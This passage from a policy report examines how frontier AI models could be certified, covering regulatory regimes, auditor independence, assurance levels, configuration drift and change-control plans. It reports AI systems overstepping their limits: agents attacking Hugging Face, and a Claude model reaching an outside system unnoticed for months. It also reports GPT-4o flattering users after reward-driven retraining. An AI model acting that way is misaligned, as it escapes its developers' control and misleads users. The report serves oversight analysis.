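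The authorities' main concern is the content of answers, above all political content. The standard also covers discrimination, privacy, commercial violations such as intellectual property infringement, and accuracy in sensitive uses such as medicine, so it includes some social harms that American companies' frameworks leave out. It gives much less weight to the risk that a model might help build a biological weapon or escape its developer's control. Government censorship rules are a large part of what a Chinese developer has to comply with, and a filing is poor evidence that a model is safe as most other countries would understand safety.

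A company that develops or uses a model without offering it to the public in China doesn't have to file under these rules. A Chinese developer could therefore use a model internally for months before any official tested it, much as an American one could.

### The regimes by stage

| Regime | Status in December 2026 | Earliest stage it reaches | Does it cover internal deployment? |
|---|---|---|---|
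| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | In force; enforceable since August 2026 | Planning, through notice of a large training run | Partly; unclear for models that never go on the market |
| US Executive Order 14409 | In force; formally voluntary | Shortly before release | No; it concerns previews before public release |
| California's SB 53 | In force | Training, through the developer's own framework | Yes, through the framework and regular risk summaries |
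| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect in January 2027 | Training, through the developer's own framework | Yes, through the framework |
| China's Interim Measures | In force | Data collection for the requirements; just before launch for the check | No |
| MONITOR Act | Introduced in December | Before release | Not through its licence, which is for release |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | Development, through limits on inputs or growth in capability | Yes, with testing beforehand |
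| FRONTIER Act | Revised since July | Internal use, through risk reports | Yes, but mainly through reporting |
| Amodei's proposal | No bill yet | Start of training | Yes, and the government could block it |

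## Who could certify a model, and when would the certificate lapse?

A certifier has to see the model and its training records, understand them, and be free to give an unwelcome answer. Government institutes, private auditors or examiners stationed inside a company could do this, or developers could keep certifying their own models.

| | Access to the model and training records | Skill and staffing | Independence | Who pays |
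|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government institute | Strong where the law compels it; otherwise by agreement | Skilled but small | Independent of the developer, but open to political pressure | Taxpayers, or fees on developers |
| Accredited private auditor | Whatever the contract allows | Can grow and hire specialists; few qualified people yet | Weak if the developer chooses the auditor | Usually the developer |
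| Embedded examiners | Close to an employee's | Need skilled people full-time at every company | Good at first; may fade as they get to know the staff | Government, or a levy on developers |
| Developer | Complete | The best | None | Developer |

### Government institutes

The EU's AI Office has unusually strong legal access to models but few people to use it. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reported in July that the unit responsible for evaluation had 36 people.

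One outside review of a Google DeepMind safety case covered a single danger and took about four person-months. At that rate, 36 people could complete 108 such reviews a year if they did nothing else. In autumn 2026, Anthropic was releasing models at a rate of about 15 a year. If each release needed a review for four dangers, Anthropic alone would need 60 of the 108 reviews. Reviewers could reuse some work across closely related models, but the unit would still struggle to certify every frontier model sold in Europe. The FAA's aircraft certification service has about 40 times as many staff. A team of 36 can check samples of a developer's evidence, which is roughly what the Office's present powers call for.

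Public bodies in the United States have much weaker access. The voluntary review under the June 2026 executive order lasts up to 30 days, down from 90 in earlier drafts, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026).

A public certifier should at least publish its requirements, because customers otherwise can't tell what a favourable result means. In ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), a group of AI policy advocates asked President Trump to release the framework for these reviews.

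Governments have classified knowledge of weapons and foreign spying that private firms can't easily get. But a government may also be a developer's customer, or in a dispute with the developer, and could use a safety review to pressure it.

### Private auditors

In *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues argue that private auditors should do most of the auditing while governments set minimum standards, accredit the auditors and punish negligence. They doubt that most governments can hire and keep enough specialists or adapt quickly enough. They also think it safer not to give one institution all the power over AI oversight. Some of them work for METR, Apollo Research and UL Solutions, which already test AI or other products, so they have an interest in who does the auditing. The division of labour they propose is nonetheless standard in financial auditing.

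Financial auditing also shows how the arrangement can fail. Brundage and colleagues cite Enron and Wirecard as warnings about auditors that earn most of their revenue from a few large clients. Other professions treat a client as a threat to independence once it provides 10% or 15% of an auditor's fees. A firm that served only the six companies in the White House accord, and earned the same from each, would get about 17% of its revenue from each client. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that frontier AI may need a higher limit. An auditor could also reduce its dependence on these companies by taking on other kinds of clients.

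Making the fee independent of the result doesn't solve the problem, because the auditor still wants to be hired again. Economists led by Esther Duflo tested a remedy on pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat. For some factories, they assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central pool and had others repeat some of their measurements. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories then polluted less. The experiment changed several things at once, and pollution is easier to measure than a model's dangers. Even so, it is good evidence that who hires and pays the auditor affects what the auditor reports. Brundage and colleagues wanted progress by the end of 2026 on alternatives to having developers pay their auditors.

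Few people have the skills to certify a model, and many of those who do have ties to developers. Brundage and colleagues would bar a lead auditor from holding shares in the audited company, but would let other team members hold them if they disclosed it. A strict ban might leave too few qualified people. By the time *Trust but Verify*, Ziosi and colleagues' report on California's law, came out in November 2026, one of its writers had moved to Anthropic, another had joined the California office that receives developers' incident reports, and one of its advisers had moved to OpenAI. None of this is improper, but a certifier would need rules on how soon someone may audit a former employer or join a company they have audited.

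### Examiners inside the company, and the company itself

Amodei's plan and the SAFE AI bill would both place evaluators inside developers. US bank supervision is one example of how to pay them. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency stations examiners at the largest national banks and covers its costs with fees it charges banks, so no bank chooses or pays its own examiner.

An embedded examiner can attend the meeting at which staff decide to continue a training run, and can notice that a monitoring program is switched off. Visiting auditors would learn of either only if someone had recorded it. Placing ten examiners at each of the six accord companies would take 60 people, well above the size of the EU's evaluation unit. After several years, examiners may also start to see problems as their hosts do, so regulators would have to rotate them.

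The EU's Code of Practice draws on developers' knowledge of their own models by requiring them to assign four responsibilities, which the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) lists as risk oversight, risk ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. Assurance staff check whether the others are managing risk properly. Their work gives an outside certifier a good starting point, but Brundage and colleagues don't count it as independent, even when the internal auditors are separate from the product teams.

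Internal assessors also need a protected way to raise concerns outside the company, because the company can overrule them even when they are right. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* cites a New York Times report that OpenAI disregarded employees' security warnings months before its agents attacked Hugging Face. Boeing employees acting for the FAA had likewise kept concerns about the 737 MAX inside the company.

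### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels, AAL-1 to AAL-4, to show how much confidence an audit justifies. Readers could use them to tell a three-week audit of a finished model from a three-year audit inside the company, even if both report no serious problem. A high level doesn't mean the company is safe, because an auditor could conclude with high assurance that its safeguards are very poor.

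| Level | Duration | Main access | What the auditor might conclude | What the audit could miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Several versions of a model, with safety filters on or off; a few internal documents; the company's statements about training | Testing found no evidence that the system can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack | Abilities that are hard to bring out; practice that differs from the documents; undisclosed models |
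| AAL-2, moderate | Several months | Some of the models' internal workings; samples of training logs and data; computing records; staff interviews | The company ran its tests as it described, and followed its own rule for this release | Problems outside the samples; hidden training runs; sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3, high | Years | Every model and all training data; continuous monitoring; any employee or decision | The company has carried out no undisclosed training run above an agreed size | Deception that compromises the monitoring or involves several parties |
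| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident records; checks on the chips; inspections at short notice by several independent teams | The company is keeping to agreed limits, even if it has been trying to cheat | Evasion methods that nobody has thought of |

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI, and recommend that the most advanced developers move to AAL-2 soon. In January 2026 they thought AAL-2 could become practical by the middle of the year with some investment. AAL-3 might follow in early 2027 and AAL-4 late that year, though they were very unsure of both dates. AAL-4 is meant partly for checking an agreement between the United States and China, where each side would expect the other to cheat.

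AAL-1 isn't enough for certification that begins during development, because the auditor takes the company's word about how it trained the model. An AAL-2 auditor can check the company's account against samples of the training logs, but usually only afterwards. AAL-3 is the first level at which auditors review the decision to start a training run as the company makes it. The regulator in Salvador's scheme, who follows every large run and can pause it, would therefore need a kind of access that auditors had barely begun to develop when Brundage and colleagues wrote.

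The levels also differ in how much of the company they cover. Brundage and colleagues warn of "abstraction errors", in which an auditor is right about what they examined but wrong about the company. One such error is to audit the best-known product and miss a riskier model elsewhere. An AAL-1 audit of OpenAI's main product in June 2026 could have been entirely accurate but revealed nothing about the research prototype that led the attack on Hugging Face a month later. Another is to confirm that the public service is well protected but miss that the computers storing the model's weights are not.

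Cost is a weak objection to audits at the lower levels. The group very roughly estimates that an AAL-1 audit costs $300,000 to $600,000, an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more, and audits at the two highest levels several million dollars a year. Even an AAL-2 audit would cost a frontier developer far less than a training run. The entire budget of CAISI, the US testing office, would buy about 15 AAL-2 audits a year.

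### What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers

Accredited certifiers already certify companies against ISO/IEC 42001, the standard for how an organisation manages its AI. A company must have a policy on AI and assign responsibility for it, assess risks and effects on people, choose controls, audit itself, have its senior managers review the results, and correct what goes wrong. The certifier reads documents, interviews staff and samples records to check whether the company does these things.

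The certifier doesn't test whether a model can help someone make a weapon. Each company decides how much risk it will accept and which of its activities the certificate covers, so two certified companies may have very different standards.

Anthropic announced its ISO/IEC 42001 certificate in January 2025. If it runs for the usual three years, it will cover a period in which the company has released many generations of Claude. It will also cover January 2026, when an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 gained access to an outside system and nobody at the company noticed for seven months. The incident doesn't make the certificate false, because a management system is supposed to find and correct failures, and Anthropic eventually found this one. But the certificate applies to the management system and doesn't prove that a model is safe.

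The standard is more useful before a model exists, when an audit could cover some of the company's rules on stopping training runs, keeping records and reporting problems.

### The White House deadlines

The accord of September 29, 2026 brought outside auditors into American policy without defining their duties. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, whose AI division makes Grok, promised to monitor risks, set up internal controls, bring in outside assessors and have a board committee review the results. Duball reports that the White House announced no means of enforcement and that President Trump called the accord "morally binding".

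The accord had no dates until December 3, when the companies met the administration's AI task force. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists what they agreed:

| Deadline | Commitment |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety |
| December 31, 2026 | Hire an external auditor |
| December 31, 2026 | Announce a plan and timetable for technical safety controls |
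| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls in place |
| January 31, 2027 | Aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance |

The White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* describes controls that would "ensure models do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways". This is a sensible response to the July attack and more specific than most political commitments on AI.

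The commitment on auditors is much vaguer. It sets no deadline for the auditor to finish, as Stan points out, so a company can meet it by signing a contract on December 31. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that the accord doesn't define who qualifies as an auditor, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. One company could keep the commitment by hiring a firm that had helped design its controls and giving it a narrow task, and another by opening its training records to a team of specialists. Desai runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI audits and would gain from stricter rules on who may do them, but the gaps are real. Desai also warns that small developers must be able to afford the process.

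The published commitments don't require a particular level of assurance, access to training records or a public report. The companies could fill these gaps by commissioning audits at AAL-2 and publishing the terms. If they don't, the first audits will probably resemble the short tests of finished models that several companies already allow.

### What ends a certificate

A certificate applies to the model the certifier examined, but the product people use can differ from that model within days. The developer may retain the product's name while retraining the model, rewriting its standing instructions, relaxing a filter or sending some questions to a cheaper model. Brundage and colleagues call this configuration drift. To detect it, an AAL-2 auditor would record statistical patterns in the tested model's answers and check that the public service's answers still have them.

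Customers make some of the changes. Even harmless fine-tuning can weaken a model's safeguards, and a search tool can give the model back knowledge that the developer filtered out of its training data.

A certifier can easily tie a certificate to published weights by recording a digital fingerprint of the exact file, which anyone can check against their own copy. The certificate does not apply to altered copies. Enforcing it is almost impossible, because if testers later find a serious danger in the original, the certifier can withdraw the certificate but cannot stop people from using the copies they already have.

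A certificate can also go out of date when the model hasn't changed. Someone may discover a new jailbreak, or write software that makes the same weights much more capable. A fixed expiry date deals with this crudely. Desai describes a new scheme for AI agents that requires retesting every quarter, but Anthropic's releases in autumn 2026 came more often than that.

Brundage and colleagues instead suggest timing each check according to how fast its subject changes. Auditors would examine a company's governance once or twice a year, review each training run, release or serious incident when it happened, and monitor the public service continuously and automatically. The certificate would list the conditions it depended on, such as the model version and the safety settings, and would be downgraded if one of them changed materially. There is no agreed definition of a material change to a model.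 If every change counts, no certificate will last a week, but if only a new model name counts, the certifier will miss changes like the one OpenAI made to GPT-4o in April 2025.

### The GPT-4o update

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, with a retrained version under the same name. The new version flattered people and praised poor ideas. OpenAI later wrote that it also validated doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

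Before releasing the update, OpenAI ran its standard tests of mathematics, coding and general usefulness, along with safety tests for dangerous requests and questions about subjects such as suicide, according to the account it published on May 2. It also had experienced staff talk to the model and a small share of users try it. The users' ratings and behaviour suggested that they liked it, but some of the staff said its manner felt slightly off. OpenAI put more weight on the favourable figures and released the update, which it later called the wrong decision.

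No test in the release process measured flattery, although OpenAI had already published rules that its models should avoid it. The flattery came from training, where OpenAI had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People often approve of an answer that agrees with them. The company thought the new reward had weakened the main one, which had been limiting flattery. Several other changes had each looked beneficial alone but may have made the problem worse in combination. The trial with users couldn't reveal the fault because it measured the same user approval that had caused it.

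By Sunday, April 27, OpenAI could see that something was wrong. That night it changed the model's standing instructions, which quickly reduced the problem. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI could do this only because it still had the old version and ran the model on its own computers.

OpenAI hadn't announced the update in advance because it expected the effects to be subtle, so a certifier who relied on announcements would have heard about it from users. Automatic monitoring might have shown that the model's answers had changed, but a certifier who then repeated the original tests would have passed the new version, as OpenAI did. Comparing OpenAI's written rules with its list of release tests would have been more useful and required no access to the model. Anyone who did so could have seen that one of the rules had no test.

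### Approving changes in advance

US regulators have faced the same problem with medical devices that use AI. A company must ordinarily ask the FDA to review any significant change to a scanner's software. In December 2022 Congress let the agency approve a predetermined change control plan together with the device. If a later update follows the plan, the company can release it without a new application.

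The FDA's guidance of December 2024 divides a plan into three parts. The first describes the changes the company intends to make, in enough detail for the agency to assess them. The second explains how the company will collect data, retrain the software, test the result and introduce the update, and gives the scores the update must reach. The third weighs the benefits and risks of the changes, separately and in combination. The company can't release an update under the plan if it fails its tests. A change that the plan doesn't cover, or one that gives the device a new purpose, generally needs a new review.

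This suits a program that looks for tumours in scans better than a general-purpose model, whose developer can't list everything that retraining might affect. The developer could still describe the kind of update it plans, the tests that every version must pass and the steps for restoring the previous one.

### When does a modified model count as new?

The European Commission instead judges a change by the computing power it takes. Under its guidelines of July 2025, a company that modifies someone else's general-purpose model becomes the provider of a new one, with a provider's duties under the AI Act, if the modification takes more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. If the company can't find out how much the original took, it uses a third of the relevant legal threshold. For a model with systemic risk, that third is about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. The Commission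 expected few modifications to be that large.

The rule doesn't apply to the original developer. The Commission treats whatever that developer does to its model after the main training run as part of the same model's life, so the developer's existing duties continue. The Code of Practice also requires signatories to update their report to the AI Office if a change, such as further post-training or new tools, seriously undermines their argument that the model is safe enough.

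The Commission's threshold of a third of the computing power is easy to calculate but a poor measure of danger. O'Brien's team restored much of the dangerous biology knowledge to a filtered model with a run that would cost an attacker about $50. The rule is meant to determine who is responsible for a modified model, and a certifier shouldn't use it to judge whether the model is still safe.

### One update under both rules

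Suppose that three months after releasing Heron, the invented model from earlier sections, its maker wants to make it friendlier. The company retrains Heron on users' ratings and adds web search in the same update. The retraining takes 3 × 10²³ operations, or 0.1% of what the original training took. These figures are also invented.

Heron's certificate came with a change control plan. The plan lets the company retrain the model's manner of speaking, provided the biology safeguards work as well as before and Heron gives in to flattery in no more than 6% of 1,000 test conversations. The company must offer each update to 1% of users for a week and be able to restore the old version within a day.

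The safeguards still work, but flattery rises from 4% to 9%. Chance could account for only about two points either way, so the update has clearly failed, and the company has to change the training and try again. Web search also fails, because the plan doesn't mention it and it could give Heron access to text that the company removed from the training data. Part of Heron's safety case depends on that removal. Until the certifier has reviewed Heron with search, the certificate covers Heron only without it.

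Under the European rule, Heron remains the same model because its own developer made the update. The company would probably have to send the AI Office a revised report because of search, but it would have to report the flattery only if it thought the flattery affected one of the systemic risks in the report. If a health-software firm had licensed the weights and made the same update, it wouldn't have become a provider, because it would have had to use more than 10²⁶ operations, over 300 times as many as the update took. A firm that did use that many, perhaps to teach Heron more languages, would take on a provider's duties even if the result was harmless.

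The plan works better here, but partly because it was written with knowledge of GPT-4o and included a test for flattery. A plan written in early 2025 might well have left out that test, and the update would have passed. The main protection would then have been the week-long trial with 1% of users and the ability to restore the old version, but only if someone was checking those users' feedback for more than approval.
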